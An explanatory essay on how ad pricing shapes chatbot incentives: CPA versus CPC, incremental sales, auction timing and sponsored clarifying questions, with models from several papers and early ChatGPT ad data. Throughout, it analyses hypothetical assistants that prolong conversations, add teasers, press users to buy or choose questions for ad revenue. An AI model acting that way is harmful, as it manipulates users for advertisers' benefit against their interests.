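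CPA also moves risk from the advertiser to the host. Suppose Heirloom launches a new kit whose conversion rate is equally likely to be 2% or 8%. At $3 per click, a hundred clicks cost Heirloom $300 either way, or $150 per sale at the 2% rate and $37.50 at the 8% rate. If Heirloom pays $60 per sale instead, the same hundred clicks cost it $120 at the 2% rate and $480 at the 8% rate. The average is still $300, but Heirloom's cost per sale is now fixed and the host's income depends on the conversion rate.

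A cautious advertiser will pay extra for the protection of CPA pricing, as Shin explained in a Yale article that Low (2017) reposted as *Should Online Advertisers Pay For Clicks or Sales?* Both sides can therefore gain from CPA when a product is new or seasonal. Shin recommends CPC for products with predictable sales, such as breakfast cereal.

The drawback of CPA is that it attracts companies that mainly want people to know their name. Such a company can promise a large payment per sale, knowing that it will seldom have to pay. If it offers $200 per sale but only one click in 1,000 leads to a sale, the host earns 20 cents per click. Heirloom, offering $60 per sale with a 5% conversion rate, would have brought in $3 per click. Hu and colleagues also find that the winning advertiser tends to have a lower profit margin under CPA than under CPC. Shin suggests that the host run a short test campaign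 to estimate sales before it awards the space.

Websites that convert poorly cause a similar problem. Suppose a host can't see conversion rates, assumes 5% for everyone, and offers advertisers a choice between $3 per click and $60 per sale. A shop that converts 10% of its visitors prefers to pay by the click, because each sale costs it $30. A shop that converts 2% would pay $150 per sale by the click, so it chooses to pay per sale. Edelman and Lee (2008) reach the same conclusion with a formal model in *CPC/CPA Hybrid Bidding in a Second Price Auction*. An assistant that offered both prices could send its pay-per-sale clicks to the shops with the lowest conversion rates, however well it had understood the user.

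### Sales that would have happened anyway

An incremental sale is one that would not have happened without the ad. Advertisers want incremental sales, but under ordinary CPA they pay for every sale that their tracking credits to the host.

Berman (2013), in *Beyond the Last Touch*, divides consumers into those who will buy regardless of ads and those whom ads can persuade. With s as the share who would buy anyway and a as the share of the rest whom the ad persuades, the observed conversion rate is:

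conversion rate = s + a × (1 − s)

Suppose the host can send Heirloom 1,000 clicks from regular customers or 1,000 from newcomers, and Heirloom pays $60 per sale:

| | Regular customers | Newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| Would buy anyway (s) | 20% | 0% |
| Persuaded among the rest (a) | 5% | 8% |
| Recorded sales | 240 | 80 |
| Incremental sales | 40 | 80 |
| Host's revenue | $14,400 | $4,800 |
| Heirloom's cost per incremental sale | $360 | $60 |

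The host earns three times as much from the regulars as from the newcomers, although the newcomers bring Heirloom twice as many new sales. A host may therefore find it easier to pick out people about to buy than to persuade anyone. This weakens the host's incentive to pressure users, but it also makes recorded sales a poor measure of the assistant's influence.

Chatbots are well placed to identify such people. Someone who asks whether Heirloom's kit is gluten-free has probably already considered buying it. Jarboui and Memari classified a million opening messages to shops' online assistants and found that almost 70% asked about a product's details, use or availability. Those shoppers were already on a shop's website, so the share among ChatGPT users would be much lower. Huang (2024) notes that publishers in general know more than advertisers about how users behave on the publishers' sites,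 and can use that knowledge to target people who will produce credited sales instead of people whose behavior an ad would change.

Berman found signs of this in a British car-rental campaign that reached more than 13 million people. Among those who had visited the company's website without renting, people who saw ads from two or more publishers converted at about the same rate as people who saw none. A few publishers performed well, while others appeared to target people who were likely to rent a car anyway. Search ads can have the same problem. Slides from the ad company Criteo (2018) cite experiments by Blake, Nosko and Tadelis in which eBay's search ads, which cost more than $50 million a year, had little effect on its sales.

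The advertiser can measure the difference with a control group. The host withholds the ad from a random sample of eligible users, and the advertiser compares their purchases with everyone else's. In the example, 20% of the regulars in the control group would buy, so Heirloom would know that the ad added only 4 percentage points to the regulars' 24% purchase rate. The host loses some revenue by showing fewer ads, but Berman finds that the experiment is always worthwhile for a large enough campaign.

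Credit is harder to assign when several hosts show ads to the same person. Many advertisers credit the last ad before the purchase, which rewards a chatbot for showing an ad just before someone buys, even if an earlier ad on another site persuaded them. Berman proposes paying each host by its Shapley value, a formula from game theory that averages what the host adds over every order in which the hosts can be counted. Suppose ads on ChatGPT alone would bring 2 extra sales, ads on Instagram alone 4, and both together 8. ChatGPT adds 2 sales if it is counted first and 4 if it is counted second, so it gets credit for 3. Instagram adds 4 or 6, so it gets credit for 5.

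In Berman's model, advertisers that use CPA can make less profit than under CPM when the last ad shown before a sale gets the credit. Berman told Knowledge at Wharton that paying for exposures is more profitable for advertisers than paying a commission on sales. This conflicts with Makhdoumi's recommendation, unless the host charges only for sales that the ads caused.

### Sales that advertisers hide

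Under CPA, when advertisers hide sales, the host also loses part of its reward for asking good questions. If Heirloom hides half of its sales, the clarifying assistant earns 6 cents instead of 12.

Advertisers can avoid a commission in other ways. MSI's *Research Recap* describes a study by Choi and Mela of an online marketplace where sellers lost 6% of the price on each advertised sale. They advertised anyway because the ads also brought people to their own websites, where they owed no commission. In simulations, both the marketplace and its sellers did better with a lower charge per sale and a higher charge per click.

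Cheating gets easier when the host charges for more than one kind of action. *Skewed Bidding in Pay Per Action Auctions for Online Advertising*, by Agarwal, Athey and Yang, analyzes auctions in which the host multiplies each bid by the estimated chance of that action and adds up the results. Say the host expects 5% of clicks to lead to the sale of a meal kit and another 5% to the sale of a drinks package. Heirloom knows the drinks are about to sell out, so it bids $100 for each drinks sale and $1 for each kit sale. The host values a click at 5% × $100 + 5% × $1 = $5.05, so Heirloom's ad beats an honest rival's ad valued at $3 per click. Once the drinks sell out, Heirloom pays only for kit sales, which comes to at most 5 cents per click on average.

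An advertiser can repeat the trick by putting the kit on sale one week and the drinks the next, always bidding high on the product that is not on sale. The host's estimates are out of date because they come from the week before. In more extreme versions, the advertiser breaks a link on its own website or fails to report an action. The ad whose sales the host has misjudged most then wins, even if another ad would be more useful to the person in the chat.

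Agarwal and colleagues expected hosts to limit CPA to a single action, which leaves the advertiser no second action to skew its bids toward. They also noted that a host could instead use conversion estimates to suggest bids per click, much as oCPC does.

### Higher prices for the buyer

Payment per sale can also raise the product's price. Dellarocas points out that an advertiser treats a commission as part of the cost of each item, whereas a fee for showing the ad is the same however many items the advertiser sells.

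Suppose a party box costs $20 to make, and an ad for it would sell 100 − p boxes at a price of p dollars. With a flat advertising fee, the seller makes the most money at $60, where it sells 40 boxes and earns $1,600 before the fee. If the seller instead pays the host $20 per sale, its most profitable price rises to $70, where it sells 30 boxes and keeps $900, and the host gets $600. A flat fee of $600 would have given the host the same amount, left the seller with $1,000, and kept the price $10 lower for buyers.

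In the published version, *Double Marginalization in Performance-Based Advertising*, Dellarocas named the effect after a supply chain problem in which a manufacturer and a shop each add a markup, making the final price too high for both.

Competition between advertisers pushes prices up further. An advertiser that charges more makes more profit per sale and can bid a larger commission, so each one has another reason to raise its price. Dellarocas works through a case with two advertisers whose products differ in quality. The result depends on µ, which measures how much faster the product's value to buyers rises with quality than its cost does. At µ = 1, moving from payment per impression to payment per sale cuts the host's average revenue by about 39% and the buyers' average gain from their purchases by about 94%. The host earns more from payment per sale only if µ is above 2.69.

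The same thing can happen under CPC if people know the price before they click, because a higher price then reduces the number of clicks the advertiser pays for. Ranking ads by bid and past click or sales rate makes the price increase smaller, because advertisers want to keep a good rank, but doesn't eliminate it. Dellarocas proposes that advertisers tell the host their current price, so that the host can lower an ad's predicted click or sales rate, and therefore its rank, as soon as the price rises. In the model, this returns prices to their level under payment per impression.

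The effect is probably much smaller for most of ChatGPT's advertisers than in the two-advertiser case. A grocer that gets 5% of its orders through a chatbot has little reason to raise prices for all its customers, most of whom could compare prices elsewhere. The risk of a price increase is greater with a company that finds most of its customers through the assistant or can show those customers a separate price.

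## When the ad appears and which question comes next

In the potluck example, the clarifying assistant's questions double the click rate while the price of a click stays at $3. In an auction, the price can change too. Each answer shows the host which ads suit the user, and ruling out the others reduces competition for the space, which can lower the price. One host that charges by the click can therefore have a reason to learn more about a user while another has a reason to learn less, depending on how their auctions set the price.

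### One ad and two bidders

*Ads in Conversations* (Banchio, Mehta and Perlroth, 2024) models a host that shows one ad during a conversation and charges for it by the click. Two advertisers compete for the space. Each ad either suits the user or doesn't, and the user will click on one that does. At the start, everyone knows only the odds that each ad suits the user. The host learns more as the user types, and in a long enough conversation it would find out for certain which ads suit.

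The advertisers bid before the conversation begins and can't change their bids later. The host commits to a type of auction but not to a time for running it, because advertisers would find it hard to check whether the host kept a promise about timing.

In both first-price and second-price auctions, the ad with the higher score wins. The score is the bid times the current chance of a click. In a first-price auction, the winning advertiser pays its own bid for a click. In a second-price auction, the kind ChatGPT uses, the runner-up sets the price.

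Suppose both advertisers bid $3 and each ad has a 50% chance of suiting the user. If the host shows an ad immediately, the two are tied, so the winner pays $3 per click in either type of auction. The user clicks half the time, so the host earns $1.50 on average.

If the host waits until it knows which ads suit, it earns this:

| What the host finds out | Chance | Second-price revenue | First-price revenue |
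|---|---|---|---|
| Both ads suit | 25% | $3 | $3 |
| Only one suits | 50% | $0 | $3 |
| Neither suits | 25% | $0 | $0 |
| Average | | $0.75 | $2.25 |

The two auctions differ only when a single ad is suitable. The first-price winner still pays the $3 it bid, while the second-price winner has no rival left and pays nothing for the click. With these bids, waiting cuts the host's revenue by half in a second-price auction and raises it by half in a first-price auction.

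### Why one host hurries and the other waits

The same holds for any two bids and any odds, as long as the host sets no minimum price. The proof takes four steps:

1. Learning doesn't change an ad's score on average. A host that puts the chance of a click at 50% must expect good news as often as bad. A $3 bid scores $1.50 today, and its later score of either $3 or $0 also averages $1.50.
2. In a second-price auction, expected revenue equals the lower of the two scores. The winner pays the runner-up's score divided by its own chance of a click, and it pays only if the user clicks, so the chance cancels out.
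3. Whatever the host learns, the lower score can't be higher than either ad's score. Its average after waiting therefore can't exceed what either ad scores today. Waiting never helps a second-price host, so it shows the ad at once.
4. In a first-price auction, expected revenue equals the higher of the two scores. After waiting, the higher score is at least as high as either ad's, so its average is at least what the better ad scores today. Waiting never hurts a first-price host, so it keeps learning until only one ad is left or it is sure that both suit.

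The user is more likely to see a useful ad in the first-price auction. In the example, a first-price host that waits shows a suitable ad 75% of the time, while a second-price host that hurries does so 50% of the time.

Banchio and colleagues note that clicks could stand for any measure of quality that affects what advertisers pay, so the argument also applies to payment per sale. It doesn't apply to a fixed price per impression, because how well the ad matches doesn't affect revenue, and a host with one ad to show has no reason to wait.

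### How advertisers respond to waiting

The $2.25 assumes that first-price advertisers keep bidding $3. They wouldn't, because they can predict that the host will wait. An advertiser whose ad suits the user will then face no competition half the time, and a very low bid would still win. Banchio and colleagues derive the best bid for an advertiser that values a click at v:

bid = ∫₀ᵛ y f(y) dy ÷ [(1 − p)/p + F(v)]

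Here p is the chance that an ad suits the user, F(v) is the chance that the rival values a click at less than v, and f is the corresponding density. The term (1 − p)/p lowers the bid below the usual first-price level, and it grows as suitable ads become rarer.

If the value of a click is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $6 and p is 50%, the formula becomes v² ÷ (12 + 2v). An advertiser that values a click at $3 then bids 50 cents, compared with $1.50 in an ordinary first-price auction with the same values.

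To see why 50 cents is a sensible bid, suppose the advertiser's ad does suit the user:

- A bid of almost nothing wins only when the rival's ad doesn't suit, which is half the time, for an average profit of $1.50.
- A bid of 50 cents also beats half of the suitable rivals. It wins 75% of the time, for an average profit of 0.75 × $2.50, or about $1.88.
- A bid of $1.50 beats every rival, since nobody bids more than that, but the profit is again $1.50.

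If both advertisers value a click at $3, the patient first-price host therefore earns 75% of 50 cents, or 37.5 cents. The second-price host still earns $1.50, because its advertisers have no reason to bid below their value. Averaged over all values from $0 to $6, the first-price host earns 50 cents and the second-price host earns $1. Banchio and colleagues prove that the ratio of first-price to second-price earnings always equals the chance that an ad suits a given user, however the values are spread. If that chance is one in ten, the first-price host earns a tenth as much as the second-price host.

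The first-price host would earn more if advertisers believed a promise to show the ad at once. They would then bid more, and the host would earn $1 on average, the same as the second-price host. But once the bids are in, the host profits more by waiting, so advertisers have no reason to believe the promise.

### Minimum prices and a third bidder

A reserve price is the least that a host will accept for a click. When only one suitable ad remains, the winner pays a second-price host the reserve instead of nothing. With two $3 bids and a reserve of R, a host that waits for full information earns an average of 25% × $3 + 50% × R, compared with $1.50 if it shows the ad at once. Waiting earns more if R is above $1.50, half of each bid. Banchio and colleagues find the same cutoff when the host rules out unsuitable ads gradually. If both bids are more than twice the reserve, the second-price host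 shows the ad at once.

The first-price host waits with or without a reserve, but a reserve prevents advertisers from bidding only a few cents. With values spread evenly from $0 to $6, the best reserve is $3. It raises the first-price host's average revenue from 50 cents to about $1.38, and no other auction could earn more under the model's assumptions. A second-price auction with a reserve can sometimes match this but earns less for some spreads of values. High bids tempt the host to sell early, so an advertiser that understands this can bid low to make the host wait, hoping its rival drops out.

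A third advertiser also weakens the second-price host's reason to hurry. Suppose three advertisers bid $3 each, there is no reserve, and each ad again has a 50% chance of suiting the user. Showing one at once earns $1.50. The host could instead wait until it has ruled out one ad, then choose between the other two:

- All three ads suit (12.5%), so the host never rules one out and earns $3.
- Two ads suit (37.5%). The host rules out the third and earns $3.
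- One ad suits (37.5%). The host picks it half the time and earns $1.50 on average.
- No ads suit (12.5%), and the host earns nothing.

The average is about $2.06. If the host waited until it knew everything, the average would fall back to $1.50, because the auction would often have no runner-up. A second-price host can therefore profit from learning a little about the user, but learning a lot can reduce its revenue. Banchio and colleagues show that the host goes back to selling immediately if the third bid is no more than half the second-highest.

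So whether ChatGPT's auction rewards an early ad depends on its reserve prices and on how many similar bids a conversation attracts. A question about meal kits may attract several close competitors, while one about restoring an accordion may attract one or two advertisers at most.

### Users who may leave

A host that waits also risks losing the user. This gives a second-price host with two bidders another reason to show the ad immediately, but a first-price host has to weigh the risk against what it could learn by waiting.

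In the extension that Banchio and colleagues work out, users leave at a rate r per turn, and the host recognizes an unsuitable ad at a rate λ per turn. Let b₁ be the higher bid, b₂ the lower one and μ the current chance that each ad suits. If the user leaves, the host loses the sale to the higher bidder, worth μ × b₁. If the higher bidder's ad proves unsuitable, the host can show the other one and earn μ × b₂ that it would otherwise have missed. Waiting is worthwhile as long as

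λ × (1 − μ) × b₂ > r × b₁

Suppose r is 0.1 and λ is 0.5. With equal bids, the host waits until μ reaches 80%, which takes about three turns from a starting chance of 50%. If one bid is twice the other, the host stops at 60%, after less than one turn. The lower bidder is then a poor replacement, so the host has less reason to risk the user leaving while it finds out whether it needs one.

Alaei, Makhdoumi and Malekian propose a more general rule in *Dynamic Learning and Optimal Advertising Mechanism for LLM Platforms*. According to the Fuqua School of Business, the host calculates a target score for each round of the conversation and keeps learning until the best available ad reaches it, then shows that ad. The target reflects what the host expects to gain by waiting, after allowing for users who drop out.

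Their example is someone who asks about musicals in New York and later wants a Sunday matinee that ends before 5 p.m. Suppose, with invented values, that the best ad after the first message is for a general ticket site and is worth 3 cents to the host. One more message gives the host a 50% chance of finding a particular show whose ad is worth 8 cents. Otherwise it still has the ticket site. If 80% of users send another message, waiting one turn is worth

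0.8 × (0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 3) = 4.4 cents

The ticket site's 3 cents is below the target of 4.4 cents, so the host waits. If the host could wait a second time after an uninformative message, the 3 cents in the formula would become 4.4 and the first target would rise to about 5 cents. The host would then hold back an ad worth 4.7 cents, which it would have shown immediately if it could wait only once. Targets therefore tend to be higher early in a conversation, when the host has more chances left to learn.

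Waiting is most valuable when the advertisers' products differ a lot, according to Alaei and colleagues, because a poor guess then costs more. If the musicals were nearly interchangeable and the right one were worth only 4 cents, waiting would be worth 2.8 cents, so the host would show the ticket site immediately.

The rule makes it profitable for the assistant to ask questions that reveal what the user wants, such as whether they prefer a matinee, and to keep the user in the conversation until a good ad is available. If 90% of users sent another message instead of 80%, the one-turn target would rise from 4.4 to 4.95 cents. An assistant could raise that share by being helpful or by ending its reply with a teaser, and the host would gain equally from either. But if the host can show only one ad, neither behavior earns more ad revenue in that conversation after the ad has appeared.

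The target counts only what the host earns in the current conversation, but a badly timed ad can also reduce future visits. *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (2026) accounts for this loss with a similar cutoff rule, under which the host shows an ad only if the immediate revenue exceeds the long-term value of an ad-free answer. That value comes from making the user more experienced with the service and more likely to subscribe. The host should therefore show fewer ads to people who react badly to them, and more on questions where ads pay well. The Copilot gate that Zuo and colleagues trained on reviewers' judgments can also block an ad that a revenue target would allow.

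### A question about running shoes

The host can also influence what it learns by choosing the next question. Perplexity experimented with sponsored follow-up questions before it gave up ads. *Sponsored Questions and How to Auction Them* (Bhawalkar, Psomas and Wang, 2025) analyzes how a host might sell them. In its model, a "question" can be one the assistant asks or a suggested reply the user can click, such as "I am looking for trail running shoes."

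In their main example, a user asks about running shoes. The user is equally likely to run on trails or roads, and equally likely to be a beginner or experienced. Two brands want the single ad space:

- The trail brand values a sale at $50. Its ad converts 90% of experienced trail runners, 30% of beginners on trails and no road runners.
- The road brand values a sale at $30. Its ad converts 80% of beginners on roads, 40% of experienced road runners and no trail runners.

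If the chatbot doesn't ask a question, each brand has an average conversion rate of 30%. The ad space is worth 0.3 × $50 = $15 to the trail brand and 0.3 × $30 = $9 to the road brand. The trail brand wins and, in a plain second-price auction, pays $9.

The host has two questions to choose from. It can ask whether the user wants trail shoes, or whether the user is an experienced trail runner:

| Question | Answer | Value to trail brand | Value to road brand | Second price |
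|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | $15 | $9 | $9 |
| Trail shoes? | Yes (50%) | $30 | $0 | $0 |
| Trail shoes? | No (50%) | $0 | $18 | $0 |
| Experienced trail runner? | Yes (25%) | $45 | $0 | $0 |
| Experienced trail runner? | No (75%) | $5 | $12 | $5 |

If the host asks about trail shoes, the winning ad is worth 0.5 × $30 + 0.5 × $18 = $24 on average, up from $15. But each answer eliminates one of the brands, so the host's revenue falls from $9 to zero. With the narrower question, the winning ad is worth 0.25 × $45 + 0.75 × $12 = $20.25 on average, and the host's revenue is 0.75 × $5 = $3.75. A second-price host would therefore earn most by asking nothing and least by asking the question that best matches the ad.

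Other pricing rules would reverse that preference. The question about trail shoes raises the share of users who buy from the winning brand from 30% to 60%, so a host with a fixed commission per sale would earn twice as much by asking it, as the clarifying assistant does in the potluck example. A reserve price can have a similar effect. If the host asks about trail shoes and requires at least $18 for the ad space, one of the brands will always pay it. Without a question, no brand would pay more than $15.

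Clarifying questions can also raise second-price revenue if several advertisers want each kind of user. With two trail brands and two road brands, the question would split the market but leave each brand with a rival. An unsponsored question has the same effect on the auction as a sponsored one, since the user's answer changes the bids in both cases. The offers ChatGPT makes at the end of its answers could therefore affect ad prices even if no advertiser has paid for them.

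### Separate auctions for the question and the ad

Bhawalkar and colleagues recommend a single auction that chooses the question and the ad together. Each advertiser reports what a sale is worth to it. The host asks the question that leads to the most valuable match on average, then shows the ad with the highest value given the answer. Each advertiser pays an amount equal to the value the others lose because it took part. This is the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) rule, which extends second-price payment to more complicated choices and gives advertisers no reason to lie about what a sale is worth to them.

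In the running-shoe example, this auction selects the question about trail shoes. The road brand gets a match worth $9 on average and the trail brand gets one worth $15, whether or not the other brand takes part. Since neither reduces the value the other gets, neither pays. The auction maximizes the ads' combined value to advertisers, but the host earns nothing.

If the question is auctioned before the ad, advertisers bid for the question according to the profit they expect from it, which is the value of the match minus the price of the ad. When competition for the ad is fierce, that profit is tiny, so advertisers bid little for the question even if the match is very valuable. In the running-shoe example, auctioning the question first would still lead to the same question.

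Bhawalkar and colleagues use this to construct an example in which separate auctions go badly wrong. With 100 kinds of user and 100 advertisers, it works roughly like this:

1. One question would reveal exactly which kind of user is present, and another would reveal nothing.
2. For each kind of user, the best ad is worth $1 and the second-best is worth 0.01 cents less.
3. If the host asks the revealing question, the winner gets a match worth $1 but pays almost $1 for it. All the advertisers together expect a profit of 0.01 cents, so that is the most they will bid for the question.
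4. If the host asks the useless question, the ads are worth little because each suits only a few kinds of user. One advertiser suits three kinds, so the space is worth about 3 cents to it and 2 cents to the runner-up. It expects a profit of about 1 cent and bids that much for the useless question.
5. The useless question wins, and the ad that follows is worth 3 cents instead of $1.

With 1,000 kinds of user, the ad would be worth about 0.3 cents, while the revealing question would still lead to a match worth $1. The loss has no upper limit, so separate auctions can be arbitrarily inefficient. Bhawalkar and colleagues show that this is true whether only the highest bidder pays for the question or every bidder does.

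The host also loses, because it would have sold the ad for almost $1 after the revealing question but gets only about 2 cents after the useless one. This is the reverse of the running-shoe case, because here every answer leaves two close competitors.

Separate auctions are also hard for advertisers to bid in, since the value of a question depends on what everyone else will bid for the ad. The host could calculate these values for them, but that would encourage advertisers to exaggerate what a sale is worth to them. In one of the paper's examples, two advertisers each value a sale at $10. If both report this honestly, the host picks a question that suits the first advertiser and leaves the second with no profit. If the second claims to value a sale at $20, the host switches to another question. The second advertiser then pays $3 for the switch but gains $4 from the ad, while the combined value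 of the match falls from $10 to $7.

These examples measure only what the advertisers gain. A runner who wants to avoid knee pain might have no interest in a question about trails. Bhawalkar and colleagues warn that letting advertisers steer a conversation requires great care and that policy or regulation might prohibit it. They note that most popular search engines have policies against using ad revenue to choose the searches they suggest. One exception is a Google product that places suggested searches on other publishers' pages. It lets publishers consider revenue when choosing the suggestions, although Google requires them to put the user's experience first.

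### More than one ad in a conversation

The auction models above sell a single ad in a conversation that the host can't lengthen. These assumptions no longer fit real assistants. Sood (2026) reported in *Google AI Mode is getting more ads* that Google introduced ads on follow-up questions in AI Mode in the United States in October 2026. A few days later, Schwartz found the ads working (*Google AI Mode Multiturn Ads*, 2026).

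*Google AI Mode ads appear as deep as the fourth follow-up question* (Rijo, 2026) describes the test, in which Schwartz asked which foldable phone to get. AI Mode compared five phones and asked, among other things, whether he used an iPhone or an Android. Ads for one Motorola phone and three Samsung phones appeared below that. Schwartz replied that he loved iPhones and asked whether the new folding model needed a case. AI Mode recommended one, and a second set of ads, for cases, appeared. More ads appeared on his third and fourth follow-ups.

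Having two sets of ads let Google sell to phone makers before the answer, when Samsung and Motorola were still plausible choices, and to case makers afterward, once it knew the phone. With only one set, it would have had to choose between them. One test can't establish that AI Mode asked about the phone for commercial reasons, and it was a natural question to ask a shopper anyway.

A host that can show several ads has less reason to wait. In the musicals example, suppose the host can show an ad on each of two turns, and that repeating the ticket site's ad earns nothing. If the host shows that ad immediately, it earns 3 cents, plus an average of 0.8 × 0.5 × 8 = 3.2 cents on the next turn, for a total of 6.2 cents. Waiting to show a single ad earns 4.4 cents. Showing the early ad would earn less than waiting only if it annoyed so many people that fewer than 35% sent another message.

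For a host that uses second-price auctions, a second ad also removes the main drawback of asking a clarifying question. In the running-shoe example, the host can sell the first space for $9 and then ask about trails. The second space earns nothing if only one shoe brand still wants it, but the user's answer may attract a new group of bidders, such as trail-sock companies. The most profitable question is then one that opens up a new product category, though a different question might better clarify the original request.

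Planning several ads is harder than timing one, because each ad affects the opportunities that remain. *Multiple Stopping Time POMDPs* (2017) studies this problem for live social media broadcasts, where the host must infer the audience's interest from indirect signals. In one simulated example in the paper, simple threshold rules earned 12% less than the best possible schedule.

If the host can also lengthen the conversation, it still has an incentive to do so after the first ad. Each new turn is another chance to sell an ad, provided advertisers still compete for it and the ad earns more than the turn costs to serve. The gain from another turn about the same pair of shoes should shrink quickly, since the host has already ruled out most of the sellers.

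Advertisers might resist badly timed ads by bidding less for them, but they would need to know when in the conversation their ads ran. Rijo reports that advertisers in the United States can't opt out of AI Mode separately and that Google doesn't break down results by turn. Samsung therefore can't tell from Google's reports whether a click it paid for came before or after the user mentioned loving iPhones.

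## What limits these rewards

The potluck tables hold ad prices fixed while the assistant's behavior changes. Economists would naturally object that an advertiser cares about sales, so it will bid for an impression or a click only what it brings in. If a host adds impressions that sell nothing, bids per impression should fall until the host earns no more than before. On this view, it makes no difference whether the host charges for impressions, clicks or sales.

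### Bids that follow sales

Suppose each sale is worth $60 to the advertisers, they know exactly how their ads perform, and competition makes them bid the full value. With the brief assistant, 1,000 impressions bring ten clicks and half a sale, so advertisers bid $30 for them. The prolonging assistant shows the planner two ads instead of one but gets no more clicks. Its 1,000 impressions bring five clicks and a quarter of a sale, so the bid falls to $15. Two ads at 1.5 cents each earn the same 3 cents as the brief assistant's one ad, and the host also pays for four more turns.

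The same calculation for all six assistants gives these bids:

| Assistant | Bid per 1,000 impressions | Bid per click | Ad revenue per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | $30 | $3.00 | 3 cents |
| Prolonging | $15 | $3.00 | 3 cents |
| Topic-adding | $30 | $3.00 | 6 cents |
| Click-seeking | $15 | $0.75 | 3 cents |
| Clarifying | $120 | $6.00 | 12 cents |
| Pressing | $120 | $6.00 | 12 cents |

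If advertisers are perfectly informed, the host earns the same revenue whether it charges per impression (CPM), per click or per sale (CPA), so every pricing scheme rewards what payment per sale rewards. The click-seeking assistant loses its advantage, and clarifying questions become profitable even under CPM. But an assistant that presses users to buy still does as well as one that asks clarifying questions, because advertisers value a sale whether or not the buyer later regrets it.

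### When bids don't adjust

Advertisers need a lot of data to notice that a change to the assistant has halved the value of an impression. If one impression in 2,000 leads to a sale, a rule of thumb for experiments calls for about 128,000 impressions before the change and as many after it. At a $30 CPM, each batch costs $3,840. An advertiser that spends $1,000 a month would need almost eight months to buy both, and the assistant may have changed again by then. Companies that mainly want people to know their name tend to plan around CPM and may never try to connect an impression to a sale.

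A careful advertiser can't bring the price down alone. If Heirloom Groceries cuts its bid to $15 while two other companies keep bidding $28 and $30, the $30 bidder wins and pays $28, the second-highest bid. Ad space tends to go to whoever overestimates its value most, so two advertisers that are slow to lower their bids are enough to keep the price up.

Bids can also be too coarse, because OpenAI has advertisers set one maximum bid for a whole group of ads, covering both good and bad placements. This can mislead a host that tests a new behavior on a few users. If OpenAI gives the prolonging assistant to 1% of users and the brief one to the rest, then in 100 conversations the brief assistant shows 99 ads and the prolonging one shows two. Those 101 impressions are together worth 300 cents, so a well-informed advertiser bids 2.97 cents for each. The prolonging assistant then earns 5.94 cents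 per conversation, compared with 2.97 for the brief one, and appears to double revenue. Once all users have the prolonging assistant, bids fall to 1.5 cents and the gain disappears.

The same test would undervalue the clarifying assistant. Its ads are worth 12 cents each, but the shared bid would be only 3.09 cents, so it would earn no more per conversation than the brief assistant and would cost more to serve. A host that relied on such tests would keep the behavior that wastes advertisers' money and drop the clarifying behavior, even though advertisers would pay about four times as much for its ads. Conversion-optimized campaigns set a separate bid for each opportunity, but this reduces the problem only as far as OpenAI's software can predict sales.

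Risk can affect what advertisers will pay for impressions even when they are well informed. Suppose 1,000 impressions are equally likely to bring an advertiser $10 or $50. They are worth $30 on average, but a cautious advertiser might offer $25. A host paid by the impression could raise that offer by showing ads only in conversations where results are predictable. A host paid by the sale would collect $30 on average either way, so it would have less reason to be selective.

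### ChatGPT's prices and sales

ChatGPT's ad prices fell quickly after launch. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Ads Now Offer CPC Bidding Between $3 And $5*, which drew on reporting by Digiday, put the CPM at $60 in February 2026 and as low as $25 in some cases about ten weeks later. The minimum spend fell from $250,000 to $50,000 over the same period. At $25, OpenAI needs 2.4 times as many impressions to earn what it earned at $60.

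The fall from $60 is weak evidence that bids track sales, because advertisers had little sales data in those weeks to guide their bids. Agencies were quick to buy despite the lack of clear measurement tools, according to AdNews' *Advertisers say ChatGPT Ads have closed the measurement gap* (2026). Robert Tadros, who runs one such agency, said that "the upside is in being first, not being efficient." The lower minimum also let in companies with smaller budgets. So $60 was probably an opening guess that proved too high.

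Better evidence comes from a working paper by Maximilian Kaiser and Christian Schulze, *Can Advertising Fund Free AI?*, which compares what happens after people click. Frankfurt School of Finance & Management's *ChatGPT advertising delivers more than six times less value for money* (2026) gives the main results:

| | ChatGPT ads | Google search ads |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue per visit | $0.89 | $2.45 |
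| Visits that lead to a purchase | 0.37% | 1.17% |
| Revenue per dollar of advertising | $0.52 | $3.40 |

The third row assumes an advertiser pays $1.72 for a click that brings in 89 cents of sales, which is a loss even before the cost of the goods. The click would have to cost about 26 cents to give the same return as a Google ad. If advertisers were bidding what clicks bring in, the price should have been much closer to 26 cents. Some may have been overpaying to learn how the new channel works, which is sensible for a few months but not for years.

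In August, MediaPost's *ChatGPT Serves Ads In Results On Irrelevant Topics, Data Shows* (2026) reported that ChatGPT's ads drew clicks at a reasonable rate and that the problems came after the click. That pattern also fits clicks from people who were curious but didn't plan to buy.

The figures come from Google Analytics records for 1,898 online shops, supplied by the market-research company Grips Intelligence. The records cover nearly ten billion visits over the 60 weeks to August 22, 2026. The ad analysis used only 387 of the shops' websites, and only 102 of those had complete revenue data. Of the 102, 82% recorded no purchase from a ChatGPT ad, possibly because most of them bought few clicks. At a conversion rate of 0.37%, a shop with 54 visits from ads would have an 82% chance of selling nothing. If most shops did buy few clicks, a handful of larger ones determine the averages.

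The price per click is uncertain too. The $1.72 figure comes from one account, which Rijo says is the largest whose costs are public. A shop that paid $3 a click would get back 30 cents for each dollar it spent on ads.

Other limits of the data probably make ChatGPT look worse than it is. In an earlier paper on Grips data, *ChatGPT Referrals to E-Commerce Websites*, Kaiser and Schulze credited each sale to the last channel that brought the buyer to the shop, and warned that this understates channels where people discover products. If the new figures work the same way, when someone finds the enchilada kit through ChatGPT and buys it a week later through a Google ad, the sale is credited to Google. Google's figure may also include more people who would have bought anyway, such as those who searched for the shop by name. OpenAI's conversion campaigns were also only a few months old when the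 data ended. Even so, revenue per visit would have to nearly double for a shop paying $1.72 to recover its advertising costs in sales.

### Users who ignore ads or leave

Even if advertisers are slow to respond, users may look at fewer ads or come back less often. Google studied the first effect on its search page. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) calls a fall in people's tendency to interact with ads "ads blindness" and a rise "ads sightedness".

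An ordinary A/B test mixes this learning with the immediate effect of showing different ads. One way the Google team separated them was to show two groups different ads for a long period and then show both groups the same ads. If one group still clicked less, the difference had to come from what its members had learned. People who had seen poor ads clicked less on later ads, including good ones.

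The blog post *Focus on the Long-term* (glinden, 2022) explains that a host that adds ads has to use weaker ones, so revenue rises at first and then suffers as people look at ads less, click less and return less. Google concluded that it would earn more in the long run with fewer ads, and cut the number on mobile devices by 50%.

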